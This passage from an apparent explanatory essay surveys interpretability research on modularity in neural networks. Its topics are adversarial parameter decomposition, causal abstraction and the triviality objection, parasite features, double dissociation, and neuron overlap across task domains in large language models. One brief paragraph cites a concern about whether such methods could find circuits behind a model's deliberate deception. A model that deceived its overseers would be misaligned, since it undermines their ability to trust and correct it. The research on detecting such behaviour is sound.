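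Random ablations were too weak a test of this. The output stayed close to the original on average, but some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces made it worse than random. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of $r$, and trains the pieces to give the right output even under those values. This serves a fourth aim, mechanistic faithfulness, which means that any set of pieces that includes the needed ones should give the right output.

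The fourth aim sets a demanding standard. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one changes it, so both count as needed. A weaker standard would allow absurd decompositions. For example, one could invent a separate component for every text in the training data and use only that component for that text. This would reproduce the model perfectly without revealing anything about how it works. It fails the fourth aim because the other components would interfere if they were switched on.

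Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the worst ablations found | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random ablations | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | Needing many pieces at one token | Few pieces per input |
| Frequency minimality | Needing the same piece at many tokens | Simplicity |
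| Weight difference | A gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights | Faithful sum |

### How much of the model the pieces capture

The method had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000. On average the model needed 205 of them at each token, or about 2 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well different selections predicted text, and how much of its training the original model had needed to do equally well:

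| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The losses look close together, but the last column shows that the difference matters. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. (A sparse autoencoder that replaced one layer of GPT-4 scored 10 per cent on this measure, though comparisons between such different models are loose.)

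The fourth aim is much further from being met. The researchers searched for damaging ablations and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore still changes the model's output drastically.

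The main alternatives are transcoders, wide networks trained to imitate MLP layers with only a few units active at a time. Transcoders trained in the usual way did worse than the weight pieces for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts. The researchers then trained transcoders on the model's final output, as they had done with the pieces. The best of these beat the pieces, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on clean inputs increased the prediction loss by about 0.2 when tested on clean inputs, but by about 3 when each received the slightly wrong outputs of the transcoders before it. The weight pieces increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 in both cases. This is good evidence that the pieces stay closer to what the original layers compute than the transcoders do.

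The weight pieces also seem to avoid the problem of lists that grow without limit as combinations such as "red square" get their own features. Transcoders found more features when they were allowed more, but when the researchers made eight times as many weight pieces available, the number in use stayed at around 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above).

Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves are not always the same. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the directions that pieces read from and write to, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the same network may have many equally good decompositions.

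### Packing many circuits into one network

Complete resistance to ablation may be the wrong goal. In several theoretical models, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of the circuits on any one input. Each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output, but the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it mostly cancels.

Suppose 100 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01. Their total will typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. If an optimiser deletes only the circuits that subtract, the total rises to about 0.5. With 10,000 idle circuits, these figures become 1 and 50, because the typical total grows with the square root of the number of circuits, while the worst case grows in proportion to the number. Under a completely strict test, every idle circuit would count as needed and the network would look holistic, even though its circuits do separate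 jobs.

To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser reuse its ablations across many inputs, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on a single input. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations that someone studying or editing the model might realistically perform.

A different problem arises when circuits share neurons completely. In a design known as ping-pong superposition, layers of 21 neurons hold 64 circuits, of which only one is ever active. The circuits come in groups of eight with exactly the same source or destination neurons. If two circuits write to the same direction $u$, then

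$$uv_A^\top + uv_B^\top = u(v_A+v_B)^\top,$$

so their sum is still a rank-one piece. The importance loss gives no reason to separate them, because the network needs one piece at a time whether they are merged or not.

The frequency loss is lower when two pieces are each needed at four tokens than when one piece is needed at eight. If the network fully needs a piece at $n$ tokens, the loss for that piece is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. This gives $8\log_2 9$, or about 25, for the single piece and $2 \times 4\log_2 5$, or about 19, for the two pieces together. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after finding signs that some pieces in earlier decompositions took part in two unrelated computations.

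### One behaviour in several attention heads

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token it can attend to, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. A layer's query matrix contains the weights of all its heads side by side, so one rank-one piece of the matrix can extend over several heads. Most of these pieces in the 67-million-parameter model do extend over several heads, although researchers have usually treated heads as the units of attention.

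One head in the second layer gives around 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. It would conventionally count as the model's "previous-token head", but other heads in the layer share some of this behaviour. One query piece and one key piece seem to produce it in all of these heads, and the model needs both pieces at almost every token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

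The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. That pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, such as the end of a sentence, and different heads look back different distances. The two behaviours therefore overlap both in the heads they use and in their query piece:

| | Attend to recent tokens | Attend to the last boundary |
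|---|---|---|
| Query piece 316 | ✓ | ✓ |
| Key piece 329 | ✓ | |
| Key piece 119 | | ✓ |

If the table is right, ablating each key piece in turn should produce a double dissociation. Ablating a whole head would not separate the behaviours, because most heads in the layer contribute to both.

### Six pieces or 150

To find the pieces behind one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.59 to "her". Two pathways contribute most to this prediction. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

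How many pieces this takes depends on the test. The researchers first looked for the smallest set that could make the prediction with the rest switched off, and found six pieces. They then looked for a set that would also work under random and worst-case ablations of the rest, and found 150:

| Set | Other pieces off | Others at random strengths | Others at worst-case strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
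| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces look like a module for choosing the pronoun, and they withstand random ablations. But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which suggests the set is incomplete. Other pieces in the model raise the probability of other words, and the six don't counteract them. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same gap, because the methods that found them removed as much as possible without searching for the worst case. The larger set is also incomplete, since its probability drops in the last column too.

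The model needed 160 pieces for the matching sentence about a prince, and 95 of them were among the 150 it needed for the princess, at the same positions. The two predictions rely on heavily overlapping sets of weights. The shared pieces did not include those that carry femaleness. Removing one of the femaleness pieces from the full model changed its top prediction for the princess to "his", so the male pronoun may be a default that these pieces override.

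These graphs show which pieces influence which, and how strongly, but not how a piece's activation depends on the pieces before it, so they only partly explain the computation.

### Changing one piece by hand

If the pieces can be modified separately, someone who knows what a piece does should be able to change that without changing anything else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a piece in the third layer that the model uses at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction the piece reads from and replaced the direction it writes to, so that it strongly promoted the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

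For comparison, they trained the same matrix to do this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small low-rank change to the weights. They measured the side effects on the text around emoticons and text in general. With ten training examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

The edit shows that knowing what one piece does can be enough to change a behaviour predictably, but not that this works for most behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces that seemed to deal only with them. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an account of a hackathon project on the same model, reports something similar for German, where fine-tuning worked better after the author restricted it to the one piece whose description mentioned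 only German.

### Selective use and double dissociation

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has "distinct parts that do different things on different inputs". This definition concerns when the network uses its parts, whereas a double dissociation concerns which functions fail when parts are removed. If a part isn't needed on any input that calls for function 1, removing it leaves function 1 intact. So when two functions arise on different inputs, and each needs a part that the other doesn't, they are also doubly dissociable.

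But a network can use its parts selectively without a double dissociation. Suppose one set of pieces detects that a bracket is open, and a second set uses this information to identify the kind of bracket. Text with no brackets needs neither set. Damage to the first set harms both functions, while damage to the second harms only the second function. In the 67-million-parameter model, removing two pieces cut the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.55 to 0.05, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. This is a dissociation in one direction, because the model could no longer identify the kind of bracket but apparently could still detect that one was open.

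Conversely, a network can pass the double-dissociation test without being modular in the sense of selective use. A network that reports the colour and shape of every image, using separate neurons for colour and for shape, would pass easily, but it would need all its neurons on every image. Because this network can be divided by function, Bushnaq and colleagues go too far in saying that without selective use, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". Their method would still have difficulty with it, because a split into colour and shape would need no fewer pieces per image than a split that mixed them.

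The method forms larger components by grouping pieces that tend to be necessary at the same token, so it can miss a computation that links two tokens, such as one that uses a query piece at one word and the matching key piece at an earlier word.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, worries that the approach relies on pieces that matter at only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be in use much more often. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the post points out that the method did find the previous-token pieces, which the model needs almost everywhere, but concedes that it would have trouble if a layer had many circuits that were all in use at every token, or if two circuits always came into use together. No one knows how common such circuits are in large models,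 because the method has only been tried on small ones.

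## When sharing leaves nothing to call a module

Researchers have repeatedly used looser definitions of a part to find modules they would miss with stricter ones. Two signals that share every neuron in a layer can each have their own direction, and features too numerous to have separate directions can have separate sets of weights. But if researchers can redefine the parts whenever a division fails, they may find modules in every network, and calling a network modular would then be uninformative.

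This worry is older than interpretability research. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if "running a program" is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object runs almost any program. For example, a rock passes through a series of states, which one can label as the steps of a chess program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects these arguments to recent work on neural networks.

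### The triviality objection

Applied to modules that share neurons, the objection has six steps:

1. Modules may share neurons, so a module need not be a set of neurons. It can be a coordinate in some recoding of the network's activations.
2. Any recoding will do, as long as it loses no information.
3. A network has a module for a variable if, under an allowed recoding, changing one coordinate (or block of coordinates) affects the output just as changing the variable should.
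4. For any network that performs a task, and any algorithm for that task, some recoding gives every variable in the algorithm a module of this kind.
5. So every network has a module for every variable in every algorithm for its task.
6. So finding such a module tells us nothing about how a particular network works.

Step 4 is a theorem under fairly mild assumptions, even though it sounds absurd. The usual replies either restrict the recodings allowed in step 2 or strengthen the requirements in step 3.

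### Matching an algorithm to a network

Step 3 comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. An algorithm could check whether the left pair matches, check whether the right pair matches, and then compare the two results.

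To test whether a network does the same, a researcher proposes which part of the network corresponds to each of the two intermediate results. The researcher then runs the algorithm on one input, replaces an intermediate result with its value from another input, and notes the answer. Making the same swap in the corresponding part of the network should give the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two answers match.

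The basic version of the theory assigns each variable its own neurons, with no overlap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail in a network with two neurons that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad n_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

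The network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we start with the input (false, true) and swap in the first variable from (true, true). The answer should become "true":

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Other input (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Original, with neuron 1 swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
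| Original, with the first rotated coordinate swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping neuron 1 fails because both neurons carry both variables. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates, and swapping the first coordinate works.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It performs many swaps and adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. Researchers originally had to choose in advance how many dimensions to give each variable. *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 paper on the language model Alpaca, describes a version of the method that also learns that number.

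Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a perfect match for a network trained on the two-pairs task. They found another in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In that case, the algorithm's variable recorded whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the matching subspace could be split further into separate representations of the two words, so it held the information the model needed to work out entailment rather than the result. A module can therefore be mislabeled even when the match is perfect.

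### What unrestricted maps can fit

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations, but the theory does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted invertible maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.

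A layer might only store the four objects, without comparing them. Its activations would still distinguish every input, so a flexible enough map could compute whether the left pair matches and output the result as a coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map must return an activation that leads to the right answer, and such an activation always exists. The comparison is then attributed to the network even though the map made it.

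Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do the task. On the two-pairs task, complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights, where guessing would get about half right. The researchers also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared.

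Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

On the two-pairs task, no type of map produced a successful match for the algorithm that copied the first object into a variable. Its score stayed near 50 per cent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate the problem when they call the necessary maps strikingly difficult to find, because the difficulty was mostly limited to this algorithm.

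Banning nonlinear maps has a drawback, because some networks do represent things nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so a symbol that appears twice is stored along the same direction at two magnitudes. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained language model, but a method that allows only linear maps would be poorly suited to finding one.

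### Restricting the map

The permutation, orthogonal and invertible maps used by Saha and colleagues are all linear. They deserve more trust than nonlinear maps because the next layer could usually read the same coordinates directly. But even linear maps can find modules that a network does not use.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with a rule that English does not have, which gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Suppose a layer stores the subject's gender as $g$ (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and its number as $n$ (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and later layers choose the verb using only $n$. We can recode the layer as

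$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g.$$

For "the man", $u$ is −1 and $v$ is 0. If we swap in $u = 1$ from "the woman" and convert back, $n = u + v$ becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb's form. The recoding has tied a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

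They found a map for this rule in a language model with a billion parameters. They also found a subspace that a researcher could easily mistake for a real feature. A published benchmark had proposed that a model might plausibly represent whether to carry a one in sums such as 27 + 64. Rotations did not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates found a subspace that controlled the tens digit as expected, but ablating it reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

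Models sometimes compensate for damage, so the ablation alone doesn't prove that the subspace was idle. But the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, while in a genuine case of subject-verb agreement the two directions aligned. Together, these results make a parasite the much more likely explanation. They also show why a proposed module should pass both a swapping test, which shows that the part *can* control a behaviour, and an ablation test, which shows whether the network depends on it.

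Another approach restricts which coordinates a recoding may mix. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a representation in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a recoding is guaranteed to preserve every such division only if it recodes each block separately, though it may also move coordinates to new positions.

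Suppose two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are separate modules. We replace $x_1$ with $y_1$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and keep $y_2 = x_2$. No information is lost, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so an operation on one module now depends on both. This is a good reason to reject step 2, since recodings that preserve information need not preserve modules. The example doesn't settle which coordinates to start from.

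### Unseen inputs and random networks

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on different ones. The maps trained by Sutter, Minder and colleagues scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Test inputs need to differ from the training examples in some way like this, because the maps did well on new examples of the same kind as those in training, and the parasite features also passed tests on held-out data.

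Geiger, Harding and Icard think explanations are useful because they generalise. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and our explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair, then compares the results. If the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the same method to work with arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, researchers have used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models will handle altered tasks, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

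Random networks provide a different check. If a map scores 100 per cent on a network that has learned nothing, the same score on a trained network is no evidence that training produced the module. The eight-layer maps clearly fail this check, and the linear maps do much better. But the check may miss parasite features, because a trained network may contain suitable pairs of directions that a random one lacks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with a related danger, that a swap may activate directions that are inactive when the network runs normally.

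### Setting a value and changing a mechanism

One might also require modules to be separately modifiable. In one sense this requirement does not block the objection, because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, a valid recoding always lets a researcher set one variable without changing the others, however complicated the recoding is.

One circuit for the two-pairs task compares the left pair but never uses the result. It computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects. A recoding can still work out whether the right pair matches from the left pair's result and the final answer. For example, if the left pair matches and the final answer is "no", the right pair must differ. With this variable, the circuit counts as running the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results.

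But someone who wants to set "the left pair matches" to false cannot just change the unit that compares the left pair, because nothing depends on that unit. They also have to replace the function that computes the final answer with one that uses only the right pair. They can therefore set each recoded variable separately without being able to modify the mechanism behind it separately.

Requiring separate mechanisms would therefore exclude this circuit, and that requirement is closer to what Carruthers's argument from evolution depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit came much nearer to meeting the requirement, because the edit changed only one piece of the weights. But the requirement is strict enough that it would also exclude some functions that share neurons and can fail separately, such as those whose signals pass through the same tanh.

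### Double dissociations without separate parts

Double dissociations can arise in systems that have no separate part for each function, so they may not be a safe way to identify modules, even though ablation helped expose the parasite in the addition task. *Double Dissociation* (Martin Davies, 2010) reviews several ways this can happen in the study of brain damage.

The simplest involves one system with different amounts of damage. Suppose task 1 withstands mild damage but then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily. With invented scores, two patients might look like this:

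| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient with severe damage | 20 | 40 |

One patient may do better on task A than on task B, and another better on B than on A, even though the second patient is worse than the first at both. The psychologist Tim Shallice therefore recommended checking that each patient outperforms the other on one task. Saha and colleagues' double dissociation index includes this check, since it is above zero only if ablating each task's own subspace reduces performance on that task more than ablating the other task's subspace does.

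Shallice's check rules out the explanation that a single resource was damaged to different degrees, but it doesn't rule out every system without dedicated parts. David Plaut built a network for reading in which all the connections helped with both concrete and abstract words. Removing 20 per cent of the connections that produce an initial estimate of a word's meaning mainly harmed abstract words. Removing 70 per cent of the connections that refine the estimate harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. The network had two distinct pathways, but neither was dedicated to one type of word. McClelland and Lupyan (2003) describe a similar contrast in a network that inflects verbs. Deleting connections mainly harms irregular verbs, while a hearing deficit that obscures regular endings mainly harms regular ones.

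Even random damage can make a network lose one ability and keep another. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 copies, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy lost regular verbs and kept irregular ones.

The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for inferring modules, although data from patients can still rule out some theories. Davies agrees that there is no such rule but thinks the criticism misses how scientists use the evidence. They infer the best explanation, not the only possible one. If $D$ is a double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

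$$\frac{P(\text{separate}\mid D)}{P(\text{single}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid\text{separate})}{P(D\mid\text{single})}\times\frac{P(\text{separate})}{P(\text{single})},$$

where "separate" means that the functions have separate systems and "single" that one system does both. In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, the chance that two randomly chosen copies form a double dissociation is about $2 \times (126/13{,}720) \times (1/13{,}720)$, or 1.3 in a million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 for a network with separate systems, observing one would multiply the odds in favour of separate systems by about 77. Davies suggests measuring the real figure by damaging such a network in the same way.

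Davies's reply is convincing for damage that nobody chose, but interpretability researchers often search for ablations that separate two functions. A search through all 13,720 damaged copies would certainly find a double dissociation, even though the network had only one system. The evidence is much stronger if researchers fix the ablation before testing it on new data, and if the same search fails on functions that should be inseparable, as it did in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks.

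### Many explanations of one network

Another possible condition is uniqueness, meaning that a division should count only if no other division fits equally well. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried two common strategies. The first was to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. This produced 85 circuits that worked perfectly and 45,543 ways to interpret them as logic gates, an average of over 500 per circuit. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for matching parts of the network, as in causal abstraction. This produced 159 mappings that passed every swap. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and a single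 algorithm could fit it in several places.

These numbers come from tiny networks, so we can't infer from them how many explanations a language model has. Some differences between explanations may also be harmless. Zaghw and colleagues' theorem implies that two representations can use different coordinates inside a module and still imply the same effects of changing it. Differences in which neurons make up a circuit matter more, because they change which neurons a researcher would ablate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between a given pair of causal models are not unique.

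Méloux and colleagues offer two responses. A pragmatist can accept several explanations of the same network, provided each predicts its behaviour and helps people control it. Someone who thinks understanding requires a single correct explanation needs stricter criteria. But stricter criteria may not be enough. Parameter decomposition has to withstand worst-case ablations and still produced noticeably different pieces from different starting points.

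Both responses bear on whether researchers find the parts of a network or choose them. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that whether a network runs an algorithm depends on which recodings one allows. They are willing to allow all recodings, and so to accept that a network can run a great many algorithms at once, but they deny that every true claim about which algorithm a network runs is a good explanation. Some philosophers would instead allow only "natural" recodings, or require an independent account of what the network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that such restrictions need some justification beyond predicting and controlling the behaviour already observed.

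On their view, people choose what they want to explain, which affects which recodings are worth using, but they do not choose whether the resulting explanation makes correct predictions. For example, with the circuit that never uses its comparison of the left pair, someone who only wants to control its answers on shapes and faces could use the recoded variables quite successfully, but anyone who wants to know whether it will cope with arrows has good reason to look for another description.

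## How far tasks share neurons in ordinary language models

If researchers can recode a network's activations however they like, they can find almost any module in it. They can avoid this by using the neurons or weights as training left them, finding those that matter most to each task, and counting how many each pair of tasks shares. If nobody designed the network to have modules, any separation they find between tasks must come from training.

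By this measure, large language models contain neurons that matter much more to one broad kind of task than to others. But the lists of important neurons are short, and the results depend heavily on the cut-off for importance. Studies of larger parts, such as attention heads and whole MLP blocks, find that tasks share many of them in similar models.

### Graph clusters and weight masks

Early methods for finding modules used only a network's wiring or activity. In 2020, Filan and colleagues treated a network's weights as a graph and searched for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to other groups. Watanabe grouped neurons by their activation statistics instead. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object that such groups need not correspond to functions. Two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, in which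 case the neurons do little more than carry signals.

Their own method looks for the weights that a function depends on. They freeze a trained network, give every weight an on-off switch, and train the switches on one function, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights still on at the end are that function's module. They can then check whether the network uses different weights for different functions (specialises) and whether it reuses weights when it performs the same function twice.

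The networks specialised to some extent. When one network learned both to add and to multiply two numbers (modulo 100) using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at either end. Image classifiers had some weights that were needed for only one class. Without the weights needed only for aeroplanes, they tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which often have the same blue background.

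Reuse was much rarer. Another network received two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and had to add each pair. It could have used the same weights for both, but it learned addition twice. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy on that pair fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. Removing the second pair's weights mainly reduced accuracy on the second pair. Zerilli proposed this arrangement for the brain, with a double dissociation between two copies of the same kind of circuit. So a lack of shared weights does not show that two tasks need different operations.

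### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and no built-in modules. They used 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

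They ranked the neurons in the MLP layers by attribution patching, a quick estimate of how the answer would change if a neuron took the value it has on the other prompt. A neuron's score is

$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times g,$$

where the two $z$'s are its activations on the two prompts, just before the answer, and $g$ is how quickly the model's preference for the right answer rises with that activation. Here are three neurons with invented numbers:

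| Neuron | Original prompt | Alternative prompt | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Only neuron A both differs in activity between the two prompts and affects the answer. Neuron B's activity differs but has no effect on the answer, and neuron C has a large effect but is equally active on both prompts.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They defined the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons kept for both divided by the number kept for at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

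They also tested whether the lists predict damage. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons of another task and overwrote them with the values those neurons have on the alternative version of the current problem. For example, a model might be working out 86 + 15 while the neurons listed for subject-verb agreement behave as if the sum were 86 + 16. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they did not. The results by domain were:

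| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall pattern held in every model. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

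In one example, Han and colleagues asked a model how heat ages a rubber band. When they switched off its language neurons, the answer contained grammatical errors but the physics was still right. Switching off its physical-reasoning neurons instead led to wrong conclusions about the rubber band, with the grammar intact. They used the top 5 per cent of neurons in this example so that the effects would be large enough to see in a single answer.

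### How much overlap there is

An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two lists of 2,000 neurons have about 457 in common, or 23 per cent of each list. So even two tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons. The average includes some very similar tasks. Three of the eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with a noun, and eight of the formal tasks are arithmetic problems written in symbols or words. Han and colleagues report that less similar tasks within a domain, such as arithmetic and code, also share more neurons than tasks in different domains do.

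Every pair of tasks in a domain can share neurons even if no neuron is common to all the tasks. In the earlier example of three functions running on three parts, each pair of functions shared a part, but no part served all three. The "language module" could therefore be a cluster of partly overlapping lists of neurons, as in network science, with no neurons that every language task needs.

The top neurons for tasks in different domains overlap by only 3.0 per cent. That is still around 60 times the overlap expected by chance, because two random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.05 per cent.

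The amount of sharing also depends on where one draws the line. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with four cut-offs, and the ablations with the same cut-offs in one model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap of random lists | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
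| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

At the strictest cut-off, overlap within domains is more than five times as high as overlap across them. At the loosest, it is only 1.4 times as high, and overwriting another domain's neurons reduces the model's accuracy by a sixth. Part of the change arises because looser cut-offs produce longer lists of neurons, which overlap more by chance. The rest suggests that the model has a few highly specialised neurons and many that contribute a little to several domains.

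### What the lists leave out

Neuron C scored zero, but by the same approximation, deleting it would lower the answer's score by $10 \times 2 = 20$ points. Attribution patching compares two versions of one problem, so it does not measure anything the model does equally for both, such as recognising that the prompt is an addition problem. Some neurons might be essential to every domain and appear on no list. The results therefore show that domains differ in which neurons carry the information that decides between answers, but not that the rest of the processing is separate.

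The ablations overstate how much the model depends on the listed neurons, because giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used each neuron's average value instead, again in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 per cent, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8 per cent. Losses were still larger within domains than across them. So the neurons can steer answers within their own domain, but the model often doesn't need them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

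Another possibility is that tasks in the same domain share neurons because their prompts or answers are similar. Han and colleagues used four measures of how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. When they controlled for each measure, tasks in the same domain still had higher overlap, but the effect was only about a third as large with the measure based on whole sentences as with the other three.

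These checks don't cover answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that when two tasks both require a yes or no, the parts they share may be handling the answer rather than the evidence for it. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a one-word answer, so some of their shared neurons might also be handling the answer.

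### A small model that fails the reasoning tasks

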